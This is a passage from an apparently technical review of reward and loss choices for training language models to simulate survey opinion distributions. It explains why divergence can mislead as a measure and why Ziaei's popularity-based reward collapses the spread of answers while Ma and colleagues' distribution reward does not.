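Forward KL training had by far the lowest divergence of the trained models, yet its group correlation was lower than that of the untrained model. The first row of the table explains how both can be true. Most groups answer most questions much as the whole public does, so giving everyone the overall split produces very low divergence with no group structure at all. (For new questions, that row uses the real survey results, which a simulator would not have.)

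This is a serious warning about divergence as a measure, but weaker evidence against forward KL training itself. Ma and colleagues put all 12 characteristics in the prompt but trained the model on the answers of just one of the person's groups, chosen at random. A Republican's profile was therefore often paired with the answers of everyone of the same age, or of everyone in the same region. Recall that 54% of adults and 36% of Republicans called education spending a top priority. If only party mattered, and party were unrelated to the other characteristics, the average target for a Republican's profile would be

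$$\frac{36+12\times 54}{13}\approx 52.6\%,$$

counting the whole public as a thirteenth group. An 18-point difference shrinks to 1.4 points. The correlation ignores the size of differences, but with only about 100 test respondents per question, differences this small can disappear in sampling noise.

Suh and colleagues avoided this by naming a single group in each prompt, so the target kept the full difference. A developer who prefers complete profiles could instead train on individuals' answers, so each target is the answer given by the person the prompt describes.

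### Why one distribution-based reward failed

Ziaei also tried a reward based on the human distribution, and it had the opposite effect. The untrained Qwen 3.5 9B had a spread ratio of 0.73, and this training reduced it to 0.21. The two studies used the same reinforcement learning method and models from the same developer, with eight answers per prompt. The main difference is the reward. In Ziaei's version, answer $k$ earns

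$$R_k=\frac{p_k}{\max_j p_j},$$

which is its popularity in the respondent's country relative to that of the most popular answer. The model's own answers do not appear in the formula. If it gives answer $k$ with probability $q_k$, its expected reward is $\sum_k q_kR_k$, which is highest when it always gives the most popular answer.

The next table compares the two rewards for a group that splits 60/40 between yes and no. It leaves out the extra reward for matching the respondent.

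| Model's answers, yes / no | Ziaei's reward, yes / no | Ma and colleagues' distribution reward, yes / no |
|---|---|---|
| 40 / 60 | 1.00 / 0.67 | +0.20 / −0.20 |
| 60 / 40 | 1.00 / 0.67 | 0 / 0 |
| 80 / 20 | 1.00 / 0.67 | −0.20 / +0.20 |
| 100 / 0 | 1.00 / 0.67 | −0.40 / +0.40 |

Ziaei's reward keeps pushing the model towards "yes" after it reaches 60%, while the other reward falls to zero there and then reverses. The formula is therefore enough to explain why Ziaei's reward reduced the spread, and no change in the data would change its optimum.

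Differences in data and measurement may still have affected the size of the contrast. Ziaei trained on 15 questions from twelve countries and tested only on new questions. Ma and colleagues trained on 174 questions from one country, and their model improved less than half as much on new questions as on familiar ones. Ziaei also scored only the most probable answer for each profile, which hides any uncertainty the model has about a person. Ma and colleagues sampled eight answers and did not report a spread ratio. Their model might have a low ratio if they took only its most probable answers.

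A training reward can look successful on accuracy and Wasserstein distance even when it collapses the spread of opinion. While Ziaei's reward was doing this, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 47.5%, and the Wasserstein distance from human answers fell from 1.01 to 0.84. The untrained model was so far off that giving nearly everyone a common answer improved both measures.

A weakness of Ma and colleagues' reward is that training depends on differences among the eight answers to a prompt. If all eight are the same, they earn the same reward, and the model gets no signal to change, however wrong its running shares are. The method can therefore discourage a model from collapsing to a single answer, but cannot easily restore varied answers once it has. If a simulator already answers "never" for every Kenyan, a developer would do better to return to an earlier version or train directly on the option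 probabilities.
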